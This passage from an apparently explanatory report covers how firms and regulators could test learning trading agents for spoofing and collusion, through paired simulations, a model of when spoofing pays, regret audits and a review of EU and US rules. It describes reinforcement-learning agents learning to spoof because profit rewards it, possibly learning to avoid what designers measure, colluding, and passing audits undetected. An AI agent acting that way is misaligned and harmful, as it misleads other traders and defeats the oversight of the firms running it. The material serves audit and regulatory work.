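The share of an agent's profit that vanishes when its false orders are removed can be misleading if the agent also has a good legitimate strategy. Wang and colleagues tested a trader that bought one unit cheaply, then either posted a false bid for a while or waited, and then sold. With 28 traders in the market, it earned 206.1 on average with the false bid and 201.8 without it. With 65 traders, it earned 50.5 with the bid and 46.3 without it. The gains from spoofing were statistically significant, but they made up only about 2% and 8% of the profit.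 A firm that investigated only when more than 10% of an agent's profit vanished would have missed this spoofer in both markets.

### Honest traders also move prices

The main weakness of these tests is that honest trading can produce the same effects as manipulation. In the simulations by Gu and colleagues, the market maker's genuine offers led book readers to quote lower prices, just as the false bid led them to quote higher ones. A market maker may well earn more because of such reactions.

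An investor with good research might buy a share, wait for others to notice and follow, and sell at the higher price. That profit would also vanish if nobody reacted. Price accuracy can help distinguish this from manipulation, since well-informed buying should bring the price closer to the asset's value and a false signal usually won't. But a pension fund that has to sell a large holding quickly can push the price away from the asset's value without misleading anyone.

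A large effect therefore justifies investigation but doesn't prove manipulation. The tester can then remove one kind of order at a time and see how the agent's profit changes. If the agent loses most of its profit without its large bids, and those bids rarely trade, the case for manipulation is stronger. Removing a market maker's bids would also cut its profit, but mainly because it could no longer buy through them.

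### Which markets reward a learner for spoofing

Cartea and colleagues work out when spoofing would be the most profitable policy. Before training an agent, a firm could use their results to estimate the risk that the agent will learn to spoof.

In their model, a market maker acts at regular intervals, such as once a second. It observes its inventory $q$, the number of shares it holds, and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. The book is buy-heavy when the best bid has more than twice as many shares as the best offer, and sell-heavy when the best offer has more than twice as many as the best bid.

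The market maker can post a bid or an offer for one share, post a large bid or offer that it withdraws before its next action, buy or sell one share immediately, or do nothing. At most one share of a large order can trade. The reward in each period is

$$\text{change in wealth} - \alpha q^2$$

where $q$ is the inventory after the action. Whenever one of its posted orders trades, the market maker earns half the spread. The penalty $\alpha$ makes it costly to hold shares or to owe them.

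Cartea and colleagues estimated from Nasdaq records how often a one-share order would trade. These are the chances for Amazon shares within one second:

| Book | Bid trades | Offer trades |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Buy-heavy | 10.4% | 19.0% |

Suppose the market maker holds one share and the book is sell-heavy. An ordinary offer has a 10.1% chance of selling the share in the next second. If the market maker posts a large bid instead, the book will probably turn buy-heavy, and an offer in the following second will have a 19.0% chance. The large bid has a 17.7% risk of buying another share first, which would earn half the spread but raise the penalty from $\alpha$ to $4\alpha$ per period. The large bid is therefore better than an immediate offer only if $\alpha$ is small enough.

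In the thesis, García Arenas combines the conditions for this into one theorem:

1. Offers trade most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and bids do the reverse.
2. In a buy-heavy book, offers trade more often than bids. In a sell-heavy book, bids trade more often than offers.
3. A large bid makes a buy-heavy book more likely than it would otherwise be, and the other two states less likely. A large offer does the same for a sell-heavy book.
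4. The two highest chances, 17.7% and 19.0% in the Amazon example, are close together. The theorem gives a formula for how close.

If these conditions hold, the best policy includes the manipulative sequence for some range of $\alpha$. Any algorithm that finds the best policy will then learn the sequence, although no single action on the list is manipulative. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a market that doesn't meet them may still reward spoofing.

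The thesis also narrows the term "spoofing", which the 2023 version used for every such sequence. García Arenas now calls these sequences "quote-based manipulation" and keeps "spoofing" for cases where the market maker would prefer the large order not to trade. In other cases, the market maker benefits if its large bid buys a share, because it can probably resell the share quickly in the buy-heavy book. A US rule about intending to cancel an order before execution fits those cases poorly.

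A market maker willing to trade on both sides could simply be making a market. García Arenas argues that the large orders in the model are still manipulative, because only one share of each can trade, so the extra size earns nothing directly and serves only to tilt the book. This argument holds within the model, but on a real exchange more of a large order can trade, which gives honest traders a reason to post one. In an extension where two units could trade, the best policy still included manipulation, but order size alone would no longer reveal the motive.

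### Checking the conditions before training

A firm could apply the model to its own market in five steps:

1. Choose how often the agent will act, then use past order books to count how often the book moves between its three states.
2. Insert hypothetical one-share orders at the back of the queue in those records, and count how many would have traded before the agent's next action.
3. Estimate how often a large order would tip the book in the intended direction.
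4. Check the theorem's conditions.
5. Solve the model with the agent's actual inventory penalty, and see whether the best policy posts large bids when it wants to sell.

Past records are least informative about the third step, unless the firm has posted similar orders itself. A bid has to be larger than the existing queue to make a balanced book buy-heavy. In April 2023, that took about 114 shares for Microsoft and about 2,100 for Cisco. According to García Arenas, the third condition could hold for most of the stocks even if large orders tipped the book only 50–80% of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, large orders had to tip it roughly 80–96% of the time.

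The thesis tests six Nasdaq stocks at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. All 18 combinations of stock and interval met the second condition, and only Microsoft at half-second intervals failed the fourth. These results are useful as a general warning, but they can't help a firm decide which stocks are safe because they are almost the same for every stock.

The theorem also doesn't say how small $\alpha$ has to be. The thesis includes an upper limit, above which the agent will never learn to manipulate. For an agent holding one share, the limit in each state of the book is

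$$\bar\alpha = \frac{(p^b - p^a)\,\vartheta/2 + \vartheta/m}{p^a + 3p^b}$$

where $p^b$ and $p^a$ are the chances that a bid and an offer trade, $\vartheta$ is the average spread, and $m$ is the lowest of the probabilities from the first step. With three possible states, $m$ can't exceed one third. Putting the neutral-book figures for Amazon into the formula gives a limit of at least six times the spread. To be sure of avoiding manipulation this way, a firm would have to charge its agent six spreads for holding one share for one second. Cartea and colleagues themselves say that $\alpha$ should be several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread, or the agent won't make a market at all. In practice the limit can't clear any normal market maker, which is why the fifth step is necessary.

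The estimates may also exaggerate the rewards of spoofing. In Apple shares, immediate sell orders arrived about ten times as often when the book was sell-heavy as when it was buy-heavy. Most of those imbalances presumably came from genuine orders, and traders may have been reacting to the same news that produced them. The model assumes that a false imbalance would have the same effect. A paired run in a realistic simulator could test that assumption, if the simulated traders respond to both news and the book.

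The model is probably most useful for comparing designs. A firm could solve it with and without permitting large orders, or with several values of $\alpha$, and see when the manipulative sequence disappears.

### Auditing collusion through regret

The tests so far are less suited to collusion, because colluding agents may do nothing that misleads anyone. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed an audit for pricing algorithms based on regret. Regret is the additional profit that an algorithm would have earned by consistently replacing some of its choices with others, while its rivals' choices stayed the same. If an agent chose $x_t$ in period $t$ and earned $u_t(x_t)$, its average regret is

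$$\max_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\phi(x_t)) - u_t(x_t)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a replacement rule, such as "whenever you ordered 146 units, order 177 instead". A competitive seller should have little regret, because it would already have taken any easy gain. A seller that keeps its price high alongside its rivals could usually have earned more by undercutting them.

The auditor needs the seller's prices, its sales and the probability that the algorithm would choose each price, but not the rivals' data or the algorithm's code. The auditor also doesn't have to know the seller's costs, because the seller passes if its regret is low for some plausible cost. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller rarely charged. If the algorithm chose a price 1% of the time, for example, the auditor gives each result at that price a weight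 of 100.

The regret audit keeps rivals' past choices fixed, so it leaves out retaliation. The forced-deviation test can show a loss when rivals punish a price cut, but the audit would still count the gain the seller passed up before any punishment. The audit can therefore detect collusion through price triggers.

A test that measures regret can also, in principle, detect profits from a shared learning bias. In the example based on the market that Dou and colleagues simulated, two colluding speculators each bought about 146 units and earned 60.8. If one had bought 177 while the other still bought 146, it would have earned 62.7. Its regret is the difference, about 1.95.

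The regret is only 3% of the speculator's profit, so noise could easily hide it. If the noise trader's typical order is 100 units, the profit on a 177-unit order has a standard deviation of about 35. The auditor would need about 1,300 trials of the larger order before the regret was twice its standard error. An agent that tried such an order once in 1,000 periods would take 1.3 million periods to produce that many trials. In a simulator, the auditor could replay the same periods with both orders, which would cancel most of the noise, so about 40 periods would be enough.

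The auditor also shouldn't rely on the agent's own estimates. An agent with this bias underestimates large orders, so it would appear to have no regret when judged by those estimates. Fresh random trials with known probabilities avoid this error.

Because the audit allows for any plausible cost, a seller can pass by pricing as if its costs were higher than they are. A trader could similarly order as if it expected a smaller gain. In the example, the asset was worth 1 more than average. If the speculators had expected it to be worth only 0.875 more, buying 146 units each would have been exactly the competitive response. The auditor could check that expectation for an option that expires the same day, but not for a share whose value may stay uncertain for years.

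An agent passes the audit if, under some plausible assumption about its costs or information, it missed little profit given what its rivals did. An agent that passes may still be manipulating the market, because a successful spoofer would have little regret. Failing doesn't prove collusion, since a lone trader with a poor algorithm would also fail. A firm worried about both manipulation and collusion would need a regret audit as well as paired runs.

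### What a simulated market can miss

The results of all these tests depend on how the simulated traders react. In two of the nine sets of conditions that Wang and colleagues tested with 28 traders, every trader did best by ignoring the order book. A false bid would have had no effect there, so a firm that tested only in those conditions would clear any spoofer. Liquidity also affects the results. In simulations by Gu and colleagues, the best markup for the spoofer's genuine offer was 10 ticks in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid one. The two more profitable spoofers raised the midprice substantially in the least liquid market but hardly at all in the most liquid one.

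Running the agent in many different markets reduces this risk, especially if some are designed to be easy to manipulate. The firm should look at each market separately, because an average could hide serious harm in one of them. But testing more markets and measures also produces more chance findings. With nine markets and three measures, on average more than one of the 27 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level even if the agent had no effect. Rerunning the test with new random events would show whether a suspicious result was real.

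Testing an agent in varied markets helps less if the same people build the agent and all of its test markets, because they may make the same wrong assumption in each. The agent may also have learned to exploit a quirk of its training simulator, or to avoid whatever its designers measure, as may have happened with Byrd's spoofing recogniser. Independent testers can build their own markets and keep the details from the agent's developers. They are less independent if they start from the same public simulator as the developers, or from the same few papers on how traders behave.

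Rivals can change an agent's behaviour too. Cartea and colleagues trained two market makers separately, put them in the same market, and then let them keep learning together. The table gives the average number of spoofing sequences over 50 half-second steps in Cisco shares when both market makers start with four units.

| | Market maker 1 | Market maker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 9.4 | 8.7 |
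| After learning together | 0.0 | 14.9 |

The researchers' explanation is that market maker 1 learned to sell into the imbalances that market maker 2 created. A detector that examined only market maker 1's orders would find no spoofing, although market maker 1 may have been benefiting from market maker 2's spoofing. The researchers also compare the pair with each market maker working alone, but that comparison is less reliable. Market maker 1's solo average when it starts with four units appears twice in their results. The two figures should match, but for Cisco at one-second intervals they are 13.7 and 11.6.

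To find this kind of joint effect, a tester can run the market with both agents, with each one alone and with neither, using reference traders to fill the empty places. If $Y$ is the harm to other traders, the part that arises only when the agents are together is

$$Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{1\text{ only}} - Y_{2\text{ only}} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

A firm can run such a test with its own agents but usually has no access to a competitor's. It can train a range of substitutes, but they may all behave differently from the competitor's agents.

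An agent that keeps learning after the test may also change its behavior. Mizuta's program manipulated only when prices responded to its orders, so an agent trained on historical records could pass every test and then learn in the live market that its orders move prices. Repeated testing limits how long such a change can go unnoticed. The firm can save a copy of the policy at regular intervals and test it in the same paired markets, along with some new ones. It can also let a copy continue learning in simulation to see how further training might change its behavior.

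The more runs a firm does, the rarer the behaviour it can expect to find. If an agent manipulates the market in one run out of 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the manipulation at least once. The runs must include the situation that triggers the manipulation, and the effect must be large enough to measure.

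## What firms must test today

None of the rules below requires a firm to run paired simulations or a regret audit before deploying a trading agent. European law requires firms to test their trading algorithms, but mostly for technical reliability and orderly trading. US brokers have a general duty to supervise, and most of the detail on testing is in guidance.

### Before an algorithm goes live

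The main European testing rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which binds investment firms that trade by algorithm. Suppose such a firm wants to deploy an agent like Byrd's, which learned to spoof using ordinary order commands. The firm needs a development and testing method which ensures that the agent:

- does not behave in an unintended manner
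- complies with the firm's obligations under the regulation
- complies with the rules and systems of the exchanges it trades on
- does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets

Someone chosen by senior management then has to authorise the deployment.

The ban on unintended behaviour may not cover spoofing, because it depends on what the firm intended. Byrd rewarded the agent for profit, and spoofing was profitable. A firm that did the same could argue that the agent was working as designed, unless the firm had written down which ways of making money it ruled out. The list doesn't mention market abuse, but in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, interprets the testing duty as covering abusive practices.

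The firm must test the agent in an environment separate from its live systems, but the regulation doesn't require simulated traders who react to the agent's orders. If the firm tests the agent on a recording of past trading, nobody will respond to its false bids, so they will look harmless. A supervisor could object that firms must adapt their tests to the market where they will use the algorithm. If many traders in that market read the order book, the tests should arguably include simulated traders who read it too, but the regulation is unclear on this.

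Conformance testing checks that the agent interacts properly with the exchange's matching system and correctly processes the data the exchange sends, so an agent that spoofs can pass as easily as one that trades honestly.

The firm must also limit the agent's orders, its positions, and the number of securities and exchanges it uses. Other controls block unusually large orders and excessive numbers of messages. These controls mainly prevent accidents, but they can also make spoofing less profitable, as smaller bids did for Byrd's agent. Limits on order size would not stop agents from colluding by placing smaller orders.

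### While the algorithm is trading

Once the agent is live, its trader and an independent risk team must watch for disorderly trading, and alerts must come within five seconds. The firm must also be able to cancel all its open orders immediately. These controls help if an agent floods the market with orders, but a false bid that raises the price by a cent would probably not count as disorderly.

A separate duty requires the firm to run automated surveillance of all its orders and trades, including those of its clients, for signs of manipulation as defined in Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation. That definition is broad, but the firm chooses what the detector measures and which thresholds it uses. If staff find suspicious trading, the compliance team must assess it and take appropriate action, which can include a report to the regulator under Article 16. The reporting duty is also binding,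 but it applies only once someone suspects manipulation, so it doesn't cover conduct that nobody notices.

Every year, firms must review whether their surveillance still works, including how well it minimises false negatives. This requirement is probably the most useful one for finding unfamiliar manipulation, but it doesn't prescribe a method. One firm might check its detector against old spoofing cases, while another might train agents in a simulator and see which of the agents' schemes the detector misses. Both could argue they had complied, although only the second would learn much about unfamiliar schemes.

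The annual review also includes a validation report on the firm's algorithms and a stress test. If the firm handled at most 10 million messages in the previous six months, its systems must cope with 20 million. The stress test measures capacity, not how those messages affect other traders.

Agents that keep learning pose another problem, because the regulation requires new testing for substantial changes. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. An agent that updates its policy after every trade is constantly making small changes. The briefing sets no threshold for when these become material, so each firm has to choose its own.

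### Supervision duties in the United States

FINRA Rule 3110 requires US brokers to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules, which include bans on manipulation. It doesn't prescribe a particular test for trading algorithms.

Regulatory Notice 15-09, issued in March 2015 and summarised on FINRA's *Algorithmic Trading* page, gives more specific advice. It recommends testing algorithms before use, reviewing their trading after any change, and keeping compliance staff in contact with developers. FINRA introduces this advice with a concern about "market and firm stability". Regulatory Notice 24-09, from 2024, creates no new duties but reminds brokers that existing rules apply when they use generative AI, including large language models.

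FINRA also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register, under a rule the SEC approved in 2016. If the algorithm is a learning agent, the registered designer might have written its reward function without knowing what strategy it would learn.

| Duty or guidance | Status | What it mainly covers | Learned behaviour it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformance and capacity tests | Binding | Technical reliability | All forms of manipulation and collusion |
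| EU tests before deployment | Binding | Unintended behaviour and stability | Schemes that work only when other traders react |
| EU order limits and real-time monitoring | Binding | Stability | Small round trips, collusion through smaller orders |
| EU automated surveillance | Binding | Manipulation, in practice often known patterns | Schemes that don't trigger the chosen alerts |
| Article 16 reports | Binding | Suspected market abuse | Anything that arouses no suspicion |
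| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding | Compliance with existing rules | Conduct the firm's procedures don't anticipate |
| Notice 15-09 | Guidance | Mainly stability | Manipulation that leaves trading orderly |
| Notice 24-09 | Guidance | Use of generative AI | Schemes learned by agents without a language model |

Nothing in the table requires a firm to measure how its agent changes other traders' gains and losses. The EU surveillance duty comes closest to covering wider market effects, because Article 12 includes conduct likely to mislead others or distort a price. But a firm can look for such conduct in its order records without working out what would have happened if the agent had not traded.

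### What regulators say about learning agents

The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, has addressed learned manipulation most directly. Its *Public summary AI in capital markets* names as a concrete risk that models can find loopholes and trade manipulatively. In the full study, *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the AFM holds firms fully accountable for self-learning models and expects them to prevent agents from exploiting loopholes in their objectives. It also wants supervisors to set clear accountability standards before firms deploy trading agents at scale. The study is meant to open a debate and doesn't create new testing duties. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026) reports that the AFM told firms on 1 April to build ESMA's expectations into their risk management.

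Britain's FCA also warns, in its *Emerging technology horizon scan 2026* (2026), that current systems may fail to recognise new forms of manipulation that emerge when many agents interact. Its examples are insider trading, collusion, spoofing and pump and dump, so it may partly mean old abuses in unfamiliar forms. The scan explores possible futures and is not regulatory guidance.

In May 2026, IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes it as non-binding and covering everything from traditional machine learning to autonomous agents. The toolkit includes "novel forms of bias, manipulation, or operational vulnerability" among the risks that may emerge, according to Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk*.

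Regulators differ more on whether the current rules are enough. ESMA acknowledges that the EU's algorithmic trading rules don't specifically address AI, but recommends working within them. It wants supervisors to check how firms consider AI in their annual validation, and it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act adds little, because it doesn't currently class AI-based trading as a high-risk use.

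The Bank of England has become less confident in the existing framework. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Breeden, 2026). A news report on Euronext contrasts the speech with years of official insistence that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden's main concern about trading was that similar agents might all sell at once in a crisis, not that they might manipulate prices.

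In the US, FINRA's 2026 supervisory report identifies AI agents as a new risk area. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* summarises the report's warnings that agents might act without human approval or go beyond what their users intended. The second warning could cover learned manipulation, but it concerns whether an agent does what its user intended, and a manipulative agent might do that while harming only other traders.

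### Official experiments

No regulator appears to have published a test of learning agents for market abuse. The closest effort is Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers will put language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

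That comparison resembles a paired run, but the project is about whether the models make similar decisions. Insurance Journal (2026) likewise reports that the Bank of England's testing of AI agents will focus on herding. Project Logos could also measure whether a model moves prices to its own advantage. But its simulator may not include the individual orders needed to study spoofing, because the project concerns how managers divide money between assets.

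Simulations by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, also focused on financial stability. Q-learning agents coordinated well but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run. Language models were less prone to it, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. These results suggest that a regulator shouldn't assume a test of one kind of agent applies to another.

Participants in the FCA's *Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint* presented tools for detecting market abuse. A natural next step would be to run those tools on the trades of learning agents.

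### What is known about live use

Royal Bank of Canada has said since 2020 that its Aiden trading platform uses reinforcement learning to carry out clients' orders. Such a system has less freedom than the simulated traders because the client decides what to buy or sell. But it still chooses when and how to trade, so its effect on prices matters.

Public evidence suggests that firms are cautious with systems that have more autonomy. *AI in Trading* (2026), by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, describes advanced AI in financial markets as "relatively nascent". According to The Full FX's *AI in Markets*, the review found that market-facing AI does not operate autonomously and remains under human supervision. Breeden also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but cited the same FMSB review, so this statement is not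 independent evidence.

AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) reports a survey of 323 institutions, about half of which used AI or planned to within a year. Firms that trade with their own money also used it to forecast prices and optimise trading strategies. Both can be done without reinforcement learning, so the survey can't show how many firms let an agent learn by trading.

Retail customers can already give agents more independence. On 27 May, the US broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to trade for them. The agent trades from a separate account, which limits the money it can use, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). It can trade without a person approving each transaction. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, according to The Information,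 or about one for every 400 Robinhood customers.

Many of these agents probably use a general language model to follow a customer's instructions and have not practised trading for a reward. They could still cause harm, since language models kept prices high in the pricing experiments without such practice. A small account could hardly move the price of a large company's shares, but it might move the price of a thinly traded stock.

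The Decoder reports that Robinhood holds customers responsible for every trade their agents make. But FINRA's rules and guidance apply to brokers, not their customers, so a customer can connect an agent that nobody has tested for manipulation. If the agent learns to mislead other traders, the customer may not have intended or even understood this.

### Are the existing duties broad enough?

The best argument for keeping the existing rules is their broad wording. Whatever technology they use, firms in Europe must prevent unintended behaviour, monitor for any conduct within Article 12 and review their false negatives. They remain responsible for algorithms they buy from someone else. Supervisors could ask for much better tests under these duties without new legislation.

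Poor compliance may also be a more immediate problem than gaps in the law, since a new testing duty would achieve little at a firm that neglects its existing ones. In August 2025, the FCA published a review of ten trading firms subject to the UK version of the 2017 regulation. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* says that most firms understood their obligations well, but the review found weaknesses in testing, deployment and market abuse surveillance. Some firms' self-assessments did not cover every part of the rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

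The argument for new duties is that a firm can follow the present rules carefully and still miss harm. It can test its agent in a market that doesn't react to the agent's orders, confirm that its systems can handle twice the peak traffic of the previous six months, and monitor live trading with a detector built from old cases. Supervisors could address some of this through guidance, for example by saying that a learning agent needs to be tested in a market with traders who respond to its orders.

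Guidance would help less with collusion. If two firms' agents earn collusive profits without an agreement, their conduct may be legal, so a duty to look for illegal manipulation wouldn't clearly require either firm to test for such conduct. Legislators would first have to decide whether firms should measure harmful effects that the law permits.

Each firm is also responsible only for its own systems and the clients who trade through them, so no firm has to test its agent alongside a competitor's, even though Cartea and colleagues found that one agent's spoofing may benefit another that doesn't spoof. A regulator could run that test in its own simulator if firms supplied copies of their agents. Firms would probably resist because the copies would reveal how they trade, so the regulator would need legal powers to demand them and a secure place to keep them.
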